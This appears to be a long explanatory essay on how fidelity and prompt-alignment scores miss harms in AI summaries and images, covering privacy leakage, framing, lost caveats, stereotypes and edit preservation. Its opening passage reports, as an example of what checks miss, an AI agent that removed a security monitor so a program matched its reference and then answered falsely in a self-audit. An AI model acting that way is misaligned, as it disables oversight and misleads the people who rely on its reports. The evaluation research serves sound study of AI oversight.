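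A check of the repaired testing system would have shown that the tests run again. Missing alerts cause no error, and a security team that receives none will normally assume there is nothing to report.

In the other case, a conformance check could even have rated the harmful version higher. If the specification is "the program matches the reference", the monitor counts as a remaining difference, and removing it brings the program closer to the reference. When asked, as in a self-audit, the agent gave a false answer. A reviewer could have found the change by comparing the program with its earlier version, which still had the monitor.

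## Summaries: accurate to the source and still harmful

Unlike a code reviewer, a person checking a summary has a source document that contains everything the summary is supposed to report. This makes fidelity checks easy to automate, and researchers have built many programs, called factuality metrics, to do so. But a summary that invents nothing can still reveal a patient's name or leave out the reason some people should not take a medicine.

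### Scoring a summary

Suppose a company tests a headache tablet and writes this report:

> In a 12-week trial, 80 adults took the tablet. Their headache days fell from 8 to 5 a month on average. Twelve participants stopped because of dizziness. Nobody over 65 took part. One participant, Ruth Adler from Leeds, said she could work full days again.

An AI system summarises it for doctors:

> Headache days fell from 8 to 5 a month in a 12-week trial. Ruth Adler from Leeds said she could work full days again. The tablet costs less than older medicines.

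A typical fidelity check has three steps:

1. Split the summary into claims. Some metrics simply treat each sentence as one claim.
2. Test whether the source supports each claim.
3. Average the results.

The second step has two classic methods. One uses an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. The other turns the claim into a question, such as "How long did the trial last?", and compares the answer in the source with the answer in the summary. Some newer metrics simply use a score from a language model.

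A long document may not fit into the metric all at once. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, therefore search the source for the K passages most similar to each claim and keep the best result:

score(sⱼ) = max { M(sⱼ, d₁), …, M(sⱼ, d_K) }

score(summary) = (score(s₁) + … + score(sₘ)) / m

Here sⱼ is one of the m claims, d₁ to d_K are the passages retrieved for it, and M is the metric. The formula takes the maximum because one supporting passage is enough. For the headache summary, the results might be:

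| Claim | Best passage in the source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Headache days fell from 8 to 5 a month | "Their headache days fell…" | 0.97 |
| The trial lasted 12 weeks | "In a 12-week trial…" | 0.98 |
| Ruth Adler from Leeds said she could work full days again | "One participant, Ruth Adler…" | 0.95 |
| The tablet costs less than older medicines | none that supports it | 0.06 |

The average is 2.96 / 4 = 0.74. The low score in the last row identifies the invented claim about the price. Without that claim, the average rises to 2.90 / 3 = 0.97.

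The shortened summary is accurate, but a doctor who relies on it won't learn that 12 of the 80 participants stopped because of dizziness, or that nobody has tested the tablet on older people. Every reader will also learn that Ruth Adler had a health problem that kept her from working full days. The check can't detect the omissions or the disclosure because it only compares the summary's claims with the source.

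### How reliable the scores are

Factuality metrics also make mistakes in detecting unsupported claims. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six of them, including an entailment metric, a question-answering metric and a prompt for the language model GPT-4o-mini. They trained a simple classifier to predict people's judgements from superficial features, such as words shared with the source. All six metrics did best on summaries that the classifier classified correctly with high confidence, and much worse on those where it was confidently wrong. This suggests that the metrics rely partly on the same features, although a summary that reuses the source's words while changing their meaning may be hard for any person or metric to judge.

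The next experiment used summaries that contained a known error. Ramprasad and Wallace compared how metrics' scores changed when the error was corrected and when the summary was reworded without changing its facts. A good metric's score should change only after the correction. The question-answering metric's scores did not meaningfully improve after corrections, and some of the others changed more after rewording than after corrections.

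Most of the metrics also scored a faulty summary higher when the researchers added a random sentence from the source, often by as much as when they corrected the error. Averaging probably explains part of this. If someone adds "Eighty adults took the tablet" to the original headache summary and this claim scores 0.98, the average rises from 0.74 to 0.79, although the invented price is still there. Some metrics' scores rose even when the added text was a stock phrase with no content.

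GPT-4o-mini was the most robust of the six, but it sometimes scored summaries against its own knowledge instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with Wikipedia articles altered to include false statements. In about 3% of cases, the model scored a true summary that contradicted the article higher than one that matched it. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2% of cases. Using a judge with this tendency is risky for documents that report something new, such as a trial result that contradicts earlier research.

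Long documents cause further problems. Mujahid and colleagues had GPT-4o edit summaries of science fiction stories, human rights judgments and computer science papers in seven ways that preserved the meaning. The scores should have stayed the same, but some of the edits changed them for each of the six metrics. MiniCheck's scores were among the steadiest, but they changed noticeably when a sentence expressed the same fact through a negation, especially in legal texts. The metrics were also less reliable for claims that resemble many parts of the source, as sentences that condense a long document typically do.

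Most of these metrics use small, specialised models, and a leading language model from late 2026 would probably be more accurate. But even a perfectly accurate model would pass the shortened headache summary, because the source supports all three of its claims.

### Private details

The high fidelity score for the claim about Ruth Adler is correct, since the report names her and the summary quotes her correctly. Hughes, Ma and Aletras (2024), in *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?*, measured how often summaries repeat personal details from their sources. Real records with personal data are confidential, so they started from hospital records and refugee cases that had already been anonymised. For each document, a program generated a fictional person's name, age, gender, race, date of birth and address, and GPT-4o wrote these details into the text. The researchers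 then had six models summarise these documents, with and without an instruction to protect personal information.

They used three measures of leakage. The private token ratio is the share of the private words (or parts of words) in the source that reappear in the summary:

private token ratio = leaked private tokens / private tokens in the source

The leaked documents ratio is the share of summaries that contain at least one private token. The third measure counts whole details, such as a name or a place, that appear in both texts.

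The table gives the first two measures for three of the models on hospital records.

| Model | Summaries with a leak, no instruction | Summaries with a leak, privacy instruction | Private tokens leaked, no instruction | Private tokens leaked, privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.9% | 71.5% | 19.9% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 99.6% | 47.4% | 13.4% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 89.3% | 89.3% | 17.7% | 17.6% |

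In a record with 60 private tokens, GPT-4o would pass on about 12 without the instruction and about 2 with it, but two tokens can be a first name and a surname. The instruction had almost no effect on the small Llama model. It also helped GPT-4o less on the refugee cases, where it reduced leaked tokens from 15.7% to 7.8% but the share of summaries that leaked private information only from 88.8% to 86.2%.

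The shares of leaking summaries make the problem look worse than it is, because the automatic detector counts "he" and "she" as information about gender. Human reviewers compared summaries of 100 documents from two of the most private set-ups. They found personal data from the source in none of DeepSeek-Chat's summaries and in five from a Llama model that Hughes and colleagues had trained for the task. There were still serious leaks, including a DeepSeek summary that listed the personal data it had removed, with the person's age and first name.

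For comparison, two doctors wrote summaries of 74 hospital records that were meant to leave out private details. Their summaries included 4% of the details about gender, through pronouns, and no other private details. GPT-4o included 8% of the details about gender and 12% of those about places.

Another approach is to have the model summarise first and then remove personal data from the summary. On the refugee cases, 21% of DeepSeek-Chat's summaries leaked personal data with this approach, compared with 66% with the simple instruction. On hospital records, the simple instruction worked better.

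A summary can leave out a name and still be faithful to its source. "One participant said she could work full days again" follows from the report just as the version with Ruth Adler's name does, so an entailment check should accept both, which gives a developer no reason to prefer the anonymous version. Whether the name is harmful depends on who reads the summary. A family doctor who receives a hospital's summary needs to know which patient it concerns, but a researcher looking for similar cases does not. An overseer can't learn who will read a summary by comparing it with its source.

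### Framing and emphasis

Two accurate summaries of the same article can also leave readers with different impressions. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) gives the example of a news story about meat in South Africa. The human-written summary reported that, according to a study, shops had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. An AI system wrote instead that a "growing scandal" had hit the country. Both can be consistent with the facts, but the word "scandal" also gives readers a judgment of them.

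Pastorino and Moosavi examined 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems. They call a summary "framed" if it presents the story through an identifiable interpretation, for example by choosing what to emphasise, using judgmental words or assigning blame. Three OpenAI models voted on each summary. To correct for the models' mistakes, experts labelled 320 of the summaries as well. They agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" verdicts and considered 16.3% of the summaries with a "not framed" verdict framed after all. The estimated framing rate for n summaries is therefore

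FR = (w₁ + … + wₙ) / n

where w is 0.778 for a summary that the models called framed and 0.163 for any other. If the models call 50 of 100 summaries framed, the estimate is (50 × 0.778 + 50 × 0.163) / 100 = 47%.

Human writers framed about 31% of their summaries on health and science and about 53% of those on politics. Larger models such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama often exceeded these rates, and nearly all of them did so on politics. Smaller models often framed less than humans, but perhaps only because their summaries were too poor to express a point of view. Training models on BBC summaries reduced how often they framed.

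The experts labelled only summaries by AI systems, so the correction may fit human-written ones less well. The systems are also old by late-2026 standards. Framing is not always harmful either, as the BBC's own writers used it in about half of their political summaries. Still, the study shows that a summariser can be more opinionated than a professional journalist while writing sentences that are consistent with the facts.

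Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, used a simpler measure. A language model classified each source and its summary as positive, neutral or negative, and they counted the pairs with different labels:

framing change = pairs with different labels / all pairs

In an earlier version of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), four models summarized 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, and the summaries changed the sentiment in an average of 21.86% of cases. GPT-3.5-turbo changed it in 16.0% of reviews and 24.8% of interviews, while the small model Phi-3-mini changed it in 34.5% and 26.2%. The final version covered more models, and the average rose to 26.42%.

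Most of these changes were small. In the first version, the most common change in the product reviews was from positive to neutral. Only 1.4% to 2.2% of the summaries turned a negative review into a positive one. With just three labels, a borderline text can also switch labels even when a reader would hardly notice the difference.

A summary's emphasis also depends partly on where material appears in the source. Alessa and colleagues divided each source into thirds and measured how similar the summary was to each third. In the final version, 10.12% of summaries were clearly closer to the beginning than to the middle. If a review first praises a headset and later mentions that the battery failed after a month, a summary with this tendency may include only the praise.

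### Effects on readers

Such changes matter only if they affect what people do. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment by the same researchers in which 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of those reviews. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals.

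The university calls this "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, which makes the answer "yes" about 1.6 times as common. The researchers chose rare, extreme cases, such as negative reviews with positive summaries, and the participants spent no money. The experiment shows that a strongly distorted summary can change people's minds, but not how much AI summaries influence shoppers on average.

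Choi, Ghose and colleagues found smaller effects in a field experiment on 152,634 users of an Asian website that sells cars, which they presented at a US Federal Trade Commission conference as *When AI Disclosure Backfires*. The average car cost about 62,000 dollars. Some users saw a review summary of a car's strengths and weaknesses, while others saw only its strengths. The researchers also varied whether the label attributed the summary to AI, a human editor or nobody. The table leaves out the human label.

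| Label | Content | Dealer appointments | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No summary | – | 2.49% | 0.09% |
| None | Strengths and weaknesses | 2.51% | 0.10% |
| None | Strengths only | 2.70% | 0.12% |
| "AI-Generated" | Strengths and weaknesses | 2.97% | 0.05% |
| "AI-Generated" | Strengths only | 2.47% | 0.12% |

When there was no label, leaving out the weaknesses raised appointments by 0.19 percentage points, a small but statistically significant effect. The difference in purchases could be due to chance.

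With the AI label, users who saw only the strengths made fewer appointments but bought more than twice as often, with 87 purchases against 38. Choi and colleagues suggest that readers assume AI has evaluated many reviews systematically, so the weaknesses seem more serious to readers who are about to spend a large sum. If so, an omission influences readers more when they trust the summary.

A chatbot can also adapt a summary to one reader. In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) had 50 people without medical training read expert-written summaries of health research and, later, summaries that GPT-5.2 had adapted to their questions. Participants understood the adapted summaries better, although this may be partly because they had already discussed the research with the chatbot. Chan and colleagues also found that personalisation methods can increase the risk of invented facts and of reinforcing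 a reader's biases. For example, someone who hopes to avoid surgery may ask only about the alternatives, and a summary adapted to her questions may include little about how well surgery works.

### Lost caveats

A summary of research can lose a caveat by leaving out a sentence such as "Nobody over 65 took part", or by broadening a limited finding, so that "headache days fell in the trial" becomes "the tablet reduces headaches".

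Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, studied the broader claims. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. A text counted as generalised if its conclusions did at least one of the following:

- describe a whole category of people or things without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective"
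- report a result in the present tense
- recommend an action

In one of the original studies, two specific weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary left out the doses and the 26 weeks, and the conclusion that Peters and Chin-Yee quote from the original does not mention safety.

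Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained generalised conclusions. The table shows how many of the summaries did, depending on the instruction.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse, and nobody knows why. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model's output less random, cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76% compared with a temperature of 0.7. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, but this doesn't prove that they preserve every limitation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalised in 40 of the 100 summaries, twice the number of abstracts that did.

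Peters and Chin-Yee also compared GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with experts who summarise medical articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. If 30% of the experts' summaries contained one, their odds would be 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43. The models' odds would then be 0.43 × 4.85 = 2.08, or 68% of summaries, which is a little more than twice the experts' share rather than 4.85 times. A university's press office might also exaggerate more than these experts, who were writing for other doctors.

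Some of the changes Peters and Chin-Yee counted are harmless. If a study found that drinking coffee "did not" increase a certain type of irregular heartbeat, a summary that says it "does not" will mislead few readers. They judged only whether a claim went beyond the original text, not whether the evidence justified the broader claim.

A strict fidelity check should catch a claim that is broader than its source. "The tablet reduces headaches" does not follow from what happened to 80 adults in 12 weeks, so accepting it is an error that a better metric would fix. But changing "reduced" to "reduces" looks like rewording that a metric should tolerate, so a developer who makes a metric less sensitive to wording may also make it miss such changes. The instructions for summarising research in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* treat avoiding these changes as a separate task. They tell the model to keep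 expressions such as "may be associated with", and they cover numbers in a separate rule.

No improvement of this kind helps with the missing sentence about people over 65.

Peters and Chin-Yee tested models released up to early 2025, so their rates may not apply to current ones. Two studies suggest that caveats can disappear even before anyone asks for a summary. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a language model usually interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. The study used only one model and a few journals. *SciZoom* (2026) found that the use of cautious words such as "may" and "suggest" in machine-learning abstracts has fallen 22.8% since language models came into use, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. This is consistent with AI writing tools removing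 them, but doesn't prove it. A summary can be faithful to an abstract that lacks caveats and still sound more certain than the research justifies.

### Why a penalty for omissions is not enough

An obvious fix, lowering the score whenever a summary leaves something out, can go wrong, as Adeola (2026) shows in *Focus On Facts*. The study had a different goal, which was to build an embedding model that recognises when two texts contain the same facts in different words. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists.

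A fidelity check asks only whether the claims in the summary (K) are a subset of those in the source (C). Adeola trained the model to look for equality instead:

K = C

Each training example had a text, a rewrite that kept all its facts, and a near-copy with one fact changed. The model had to rate the rewrite as more similar to the original. It did so in 0.4% of the test cases before training and 29.4% after.

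But the model became worse at judging summaries. Adeola compared its similarity scores with experts' ratings of 1,600 summaries of news articles. The correlation with the ratings for factual consistency fell from an already weak 0.206 to 0.020. One summary of an article about the football club Chelsea and the player Yoshinori Muto had received full marks for consistency, but its similarity to the article fell from 0.91 to 0.45, apparently because it left out some details. Adeola calls this the "omission penalty".

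This was one small model, and the training also made many different texts look alike, which may explain part of the decline. But simple arithmetic leads to the same problem. The share of the source's claims that a summary covers is

|K ∩ C| / |C|

If a report makes 200 claims and a summary makes 10, the summary can include at most 5% of the report's claims, however well someone chose the 10. A summary would have to repeat the whole report to get a perfect score on this measure.

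A useful measure of coverage would count only the claims that matter to the reader. If I is the set of these important claims, then

coverage = |K ∩ I| / |I|

For a doctor considering the headache tablet, the set I of information the reader needs might contain the reduction in headache days, the dizziness and the lack of older participants. The summary mentions only the first, so its coverage is 1/3. Someone planning the next trial might instead need to know that this one had 80 participants and lasted 12 weeks. The request "summarise this report" doesn't specify I, so somebody has to work out what belongs in it.

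### Scoring fidelity, coverage, privacy and framing separately

Fidelity, coverage, privacy and framing need separate scores because they require different information. Scoring privacy requires a list of facts that the summary's reader should not receive. Framing can be scored by comparing the sentiment of the source and the summary, as Alessa and colleagues do, or by counting the favourable and unfavourable claims in each. The report on the tablet has two favourable claims (fewer headache days and Ruth Adler's statement) and two unfavourable ones (the dizziness and the lack of older participants).

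Suppose someone replaces the shortened summary with this one:

> Headache days fell from 8 to 5 a month, but 12 of 80 participants stopped because of dizziness, and nobody over 65 took part.

The table compares the two, assuming that the source supports every claim in both.

| Score | What the overseer needs besides the two texts | Shortened summary | New summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Nothing | 100% | 100% |
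| Coverage | What the reader needs to know | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Privacy | What the reader should not learn | 1 private fact leaked | none leaked |
| Framing (favourable to unfavourable claims; 2 to 2 in the source) | A judgement of which claims are favourable | 2 to 0 | 1 to 2 |

Both summaries have the same fidelity score, although the new one is much safer for a doctor to rely on. The new summary is slightly more negative than the report because removing Ruth Adler's statement also removed a favourable claim. Most doctors would probably not mind losing one anecdote, but a simple count gives it the same weight as the trial's main result.

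Averaging the four scores would hide such differences and let a perfect fidelity score offset a leaked name. It would be safer to set a minimum for each score and reject any summary that falls below one of them.

The lists of important and private facts take work, but nobody has to write them from scratch for every document. A medical publisher could require every summary of a drug trial to say how many participants dropped out and which groups the trial excluded, and forbid it to name any participant. These rules would have prevented both problems in the headache summary. But if a summary left out a caveat that matters in only one trial, such as a manufacturing fault in half of the tablets, someone who knew the subject would have to read the source to notice.

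## Images: what prompt matching leaves unexamined

A generated image usually has no source document to check it against. Often the only description of what it should show is a one-line prompt, so the model determines most of what appears in the picture. A prompt-alignment score covers only the few things the prompt mentions.

### Scoring a doctor beside a red car

Suppose a clinic wants a picture for its website and enters the prompt "a doctor beside a red car". To compute a prompt-alignment score, a language model turns this prompt into yes/no questions, and a vision-language model, which can read both images and text, answers them from the picture. If question i has the answer aᵢ (1 for "yes", 0 for "no") and the weight wᵢ, the score is

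score = (w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

The table gives the scores of five possible pictures when all four questions have the same weight.

| Picture | Is there a doctor? | Is there a car? | Is the car red? | Is the doctor beside the car? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor beside a red car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| The same, with a drug company's logo on the doctor's coat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
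| The same, with the face of a real doctor whom patients would recognise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| The same, with the doctor posing in underwear and a stethoscope | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| A doctor beside a blue car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

The logo suggests that the clinic endorses the company. The real doctor may never have agreed to advertise the company, and the third addition would embarrass the clinic and insult its staff. But only the picture with the blue car, which is harmless, loses points.

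A fifth question, "Is there anything else in the picture?", wouldn't help. The answer would always be yes, because the prompt doesn't mention the street, the sky or the doctor's shoes either.

Earlier methods scored pictures without a list of questions. CLIPScore uses a model called CLIP to convert the whole prompt and the whole picture into lists of numbers, and the score is higher the more similar the lists are. In *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) compared 26 image generators and found a correlation of only 0.42 between CLIPScore and people's ratings of alignment. For prompts about the number and positions of objects, they also used a program that detects objects. The weighted checklists of WeGenBench, a current benchmark, are easier to interpret because they show which questions a picture failed, but they cover the logo only if someone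 includes a question about it.

### Stereotyped defaults

The clinic's prompt doesn't specify the doctor's gender, age or skin colour, but the picture has to show all three. There is nothing wrong with one picture of a white male doctor, but if nearly every such prompt produces one, the harm lies in the whole set of pictures, as with the vouchers that went mostly to men.

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured such defaults with groups of three prompts. One group consists of "A mover helping with relocation" and two versions of the same sentence, one with "a man mover" and one with "a woman mover". The neutral prompt shows what the generator does by default, and the other two show whether it follows requests that match or contradict the stereotype.

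Dai and colleagues started from two collections of stereotypes that people had written as pairs of sentences, and used a language model to turn them into 4,705 scenes. The image generator Qwen-Image produced three pictures for each prompt. The researchers kept the 1,831 scenes in which at least one of two AI judges rated the neutral pictures closer to the stereotyped ones than to the opposite ones.

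A vision-language model then classified each neutral picture as showing the stereotype, its opposite or neither. It labeled 52.5% of the pictures as showing the stereotype and 5.4% as showing the opposite. GPT-5.4, a more cautious judge, labeled 60% as neither, 37.0% as showing the stereotype and 3.5% as showing the opposite.

These shares are much higher than they would be for ordinary prompts, because Dai and colleagues chose scenes in which Qwen-Image already had a stereotyped default. Even among the original 4,705 scenes, only about a third leaned towards the stereotype. However, the defaults weren't an accident of the first pictures. When the researchers generated new pictures for 300 selected and 300 rejected scenes, 61.2% of the selected scenes leaned towards the stereotype again, compared with 8.7% of the rejected ones.

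Other generators also produced stereotyped pictures from the neutral prompts. The table shows how often each generator's pictures matched those prompts and how stereotyped they were, on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Generator | Pictures that match the prompt | Mean stereotype score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 77.9% | 3.22 |
| Qwen-Image | 87.5% | 3.39 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 98.2% | 3.16 |
| GPT Image 2 | 99.6% | 3.49 |

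GPT Image 2 matched the prompt almost perfectly and had the highest stereotype score. The differences in the last column are small, but they show that a large improvement in prompt matching need not reduce stereotyping. Nano Banana 2's score may understate its stereotyping, since it returned no picture for 21.2% of the requests, mostly ones about race, religion and profession.

Stating the attribute in the prompt helps only partly. Qwen-Image followed 72.0% of requests for the stereotype and 48.1% of requests for its opposite. In scenes where all three neutral pictures had shown the stereotype, the shares were 97% and 54%, and 31% of the pictures that should have shown the opposite showed the stereotype instead. For "a woman mover", it drew a man every time. An alignment score would catch this error because it would check whether the mover is a woman. If the user doesn't think to specify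 the mover's gender, the model still draws a man, but the picture gets a perfect score because gender isn't checked.

Some stereotypes are also hard to measure in pictures. For sexual orientation, disability, nationality and social class, the judges answered "neither" for more than 70% of the neutral pictures. A low rate of stereotypes in these categories may only mean that the judges couldn't recognise them.

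### Whether debiased images still match the prompt

Dai and colleagues tried two ways of making Qwen-Image's pictures less stereotyped. In the first, a language model rewrote the prompt, for example by adding "regardless of gender" to the sentence about the mover. The second, called steering, leaves the prompt alone and changes the numbers into which the generator converts it. If e is the list of numbers for the neutral prompt, steering replaces it with

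e + 2 × (E(opposite) − E(stereotype))

where E converts a text into such numbers. The two texts might be the prompts with "a woman mover" and "a man mover".

A picture of an empty room contains no stereotype but is useless to someone who asked for a mover. The researchers therefore combined both measures. If b is the stereotype score of a picture and Y is 1 if the picture still matches the neutral prompt and 0 if it doesn't, then

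S = 100 × average of Y × (1 − b/5)

A matching picture with a stereotype score of 2 contributes 60 points, and a picture of the wrong scene contributes none.

| Method | Information about the stereotype | Mean stereotype score | Pictures that match the prompt | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 3.39 | 87.5% | 27.4 |
| Rewriting | none | 3.01 | 76.4% | 26.6 |
| Rewriting | the most similar entry in a database | 2.85 | 77.1% | 30.3 |
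| Rewriting | the correct stereotype | 2.60 | 80.4% | 36.0 |
| Steering with the two explicit prompts | the correct stereotype | 1.99 | 67.5% | 36.9 |
| Steering with two new scenes written by a language model | the correct stereotype | 1.01 | 23.2% | 14.8 |

All these methods made the pictures match the prompt less often, so someone who judged them by prompt alignment alone would reject every one. The last method would be the choice of someone who looked only at stereotypes, but more than three quarters of its pictures no longer match the prompt.

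The best results require knowing in advance which stereotype a prompt evokes. The database search found the right entry for only 40% of the prompts, and when the researchers removed that entry, no method did better than leaving the generator unchanged. Even the gains with the correct stereotype are uncertain. The model that wrote the new prompts also scored the pictures. A different judge's scores for 297 of the scenes also showed a decrease in stereotypes, but no significant improvement in S.

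### Nudity and watermarks

Image generators have also added nudity and violence that nobody requested. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, several models, including versions of Stable Diffusion, produced inappropriate images for more than 10% of non-toxic prompts, while the best models did so for less than 1%. The prompts came from a collection of real requests known to produce such images, so the rates for everyday prompts were presumably lower.

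Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared three versions of Stable Diffusion in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*. They used 1,334 prompts likely to produce unsafe images and generated ten images for each. The average share of images flagged by a safety checker fell from 20.9% in version 1.5 to 14.4% in version 2.1 and 11.3% in version XL. Many of the prompts used openly sexual words, so these figures mix requested and unrequested content. A clearer example of unrequested content came from a prompt for the style of Miles Johnston, an artist known for surreal pencil drawings. Version 1.5 generated images of nude women, and version XL did not.

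But another kind of unrequested content increased. Wu and colleagues prompted for images of ten occupations without mentioning gender. Version 1.5 showed only one gender for two of them, and version XL for eight. An overseer who checked only for nudity would have seen steady progress and missed this change.

Copying is harder to detect. Lee and colleagues searched for the watermarks that picture agencies print across their photographs, but these are only a rough sign of copying, since a picture can reproduce a protected cartoon character without one. One generator, GigaGAN, almost never produced watermarks because its developers had removed watermarked images from the training data. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so their rates are weak evidence about current generators.

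### Scoring consistency and harm separately

A picture can also be dangerous without showing anything shocking. For instance, a cheerful poster about children's cough syrup could recommend ten times the safe dose. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this functional visual harm, meaning harm through what a picture enables people to do or believe. The benchmark has 669 prompts for such pictures, which include instructions for dangerous actions, forged records and imitations of official notices.

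Three AI judges gave each picture three scores from 1 to 5:

- Prompt-image consistency measures how well the picture shows the requested content and form, regardless of safety.
- Target harm realization measures how completely the picture contains the harmful material.
- Harmful artifact usability measures how well the picture would work for the harmful purpose.

The 11 generators refused only 2.45% of the requests on average. GPT Image 2 refused the most (5.38%), but the pictures it produced scored highest for consistency (4.64) and harm realization (4.93). Wan 2.7 Image scored lowest on both (3.73 and 3.68). On 300 of the pictures, the automatic scores agreed closely with people's ratings.

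These prompts openly ask for something harmful, so consistency and harm rise together, and the benchmark doesn't measure harm outside the request. Its scoring method would still be useful for harmless prompts. The picture of the doctor in underwear would score high on consistency and, with a suitable scale for sexual content, high on harm. As with summaries, averaging the two scores would hide the harm.

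Zhu and colleagues also tested existing safety detectors on 500 such harmful pictures and 200 harmless ones of the same types. Five specialised detectors detected between 1.6% and 44.0% of the harmful pictures. GPT-5.4 detected 62.6% with a general safety policy and 90.8% when it had to check separate conditions for each harmful function: whether the relevant content is there, whether it could do real harm, whether the design supports that harm and whether anything in the picture neutralises it.

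GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms on the 200 harmless pictures with either method, but with a sample this small, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, a service that generated a million harmless pictures a day would have about 15,000 false alarms daily.

### Edits have a baseline

Suppose the clinic likes its picture and asks an image editor to make the car blue. The original now serves as a baseline, since it shows what the doctor, the street and the sky looked like before the edit. The overseer no longer needs a list of everything that might go wrong, and can compare the two pictures to test the frame condition "everything else stays the same". The comparison will reveal a change to the doctor's face or a new logo, even though the request mentions neither.

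A useful test has to separate the changes that belong to the edit from those that don't. The simplest test, comparing every pixel outside the car, would not do this. A blue car also casts a blue reflection on a wet road, and a request such as "make it night" should change almost every pixel. AI editors also often redraw the whole picture, which causes tiny differences that no viewer would notice. Three recent benchmarks separate these changes in different ways.

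In *GEditBench v2*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that compares two edits of the same picture and chooses the one that preserves more. To produce training examples for edits of objects and people, they used programs that divided each picture into an edited region and the rest. Outside the edited region, the programs measured how far the details and content had changed. Inside it, they measured only what the edit should leave alone. If the edit changed an object's colour, they compared the brightness pattern, which shows whether the object has kept its structure. If it changed a person's hairstyle, they would compare the face and body but not the hair.

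The resulting judge agreed with experts on 81.8% of 3,506 pairs, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.1. Jiang and colleagues then used it to rate the preservation of 16 image editors on 1,200 edits, while GPT-4o rated how well they followed instructions. They converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A difference of d points means that the better-rated editor should win a share of

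1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the comparisons. GPT Image 1.5 came first for following instructions, with 1,260 points, but second to last for preservation, with 846. GLM-Image had almost exactly the opposite result, coming last for instructions with 787 points and first for preservation with 1,109. By the formula, GPT Image 1.5 should win about 94% of their comparisons on instructions, and GLM-Image about 82% of those on preservation.

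GLM-Image's success is partly misleading, because an editor that changes very little automatically preserves a lot. Jiang and colleagues call this the "under-editing" trap. An editor that returned the original picture untouched would preserve it perfectly, so a preservation score is meaningful only alongside a score for the edit itself. Nano Banana Pro did well on both, with 1,126 and 1,108 points.

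In *TECCI*, Agrawal, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had people rate image edits. They collected 1,934 new photographs, which no model could have seen in training, and wrote or generated 7,550 deliberately difficult editing instructions for them. Five raters then scored each editing model's results for 1,315 of these instructions from 1 to 5 on three criteria. An edit succeeded on a criterion if its average rating was at least 4.5, and it succeeded overall only if it did so on all three.

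| Editor | Followed the instruction | Preserved the rest | Visual quality | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 46.0% | 42.1% | 38.0% | 22.3% |
| Grok Imagine Pro | 46.9% | 39.2% | 36.6% | 20.0% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 45.6% | 35.3% | 34.4% | 19.7% |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 41.4% | 38.4% | 28.5% | 16.7% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 42.0% | 9.6% | 21.0% | 5.7% |

Judged only on whether it followed the instruction, GPT Image 1.5 would rank close to the other models, but it preserved the rest of the picture in fewer than one case in ten. People and a trained judge independently found this same weakness. Percentages were low overall partly because the instructions were difficult and the threshold was high.

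He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *From Evaluation to Evolution*, present WeGenEditBench, which uses checklists. For each of 2,740 tasks, a list drawn up in advance contains both the requested changes and the things that must stay the same, and every editor faces the same list. A vision-language model has to record its evidence and a deduction for each item before it gives any overall scores. For edits of a single picture, the total is

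0.6 × edit + 0.2 × preservation + 0.2 × visual quality − penalty

where each score runs from 0 to 5 and the penalty covers errors specific to the type of task. Suppose an editor turns the car a perfect blue in a beautiful picture but replaces the doctor and the whole street. With 5 points for the edit, 0 for preservation, 5 for quality and no penalty, the total is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4 out of 5. For edits that combine several pictures, He and colleagues weight preservation as heavily as the edit.

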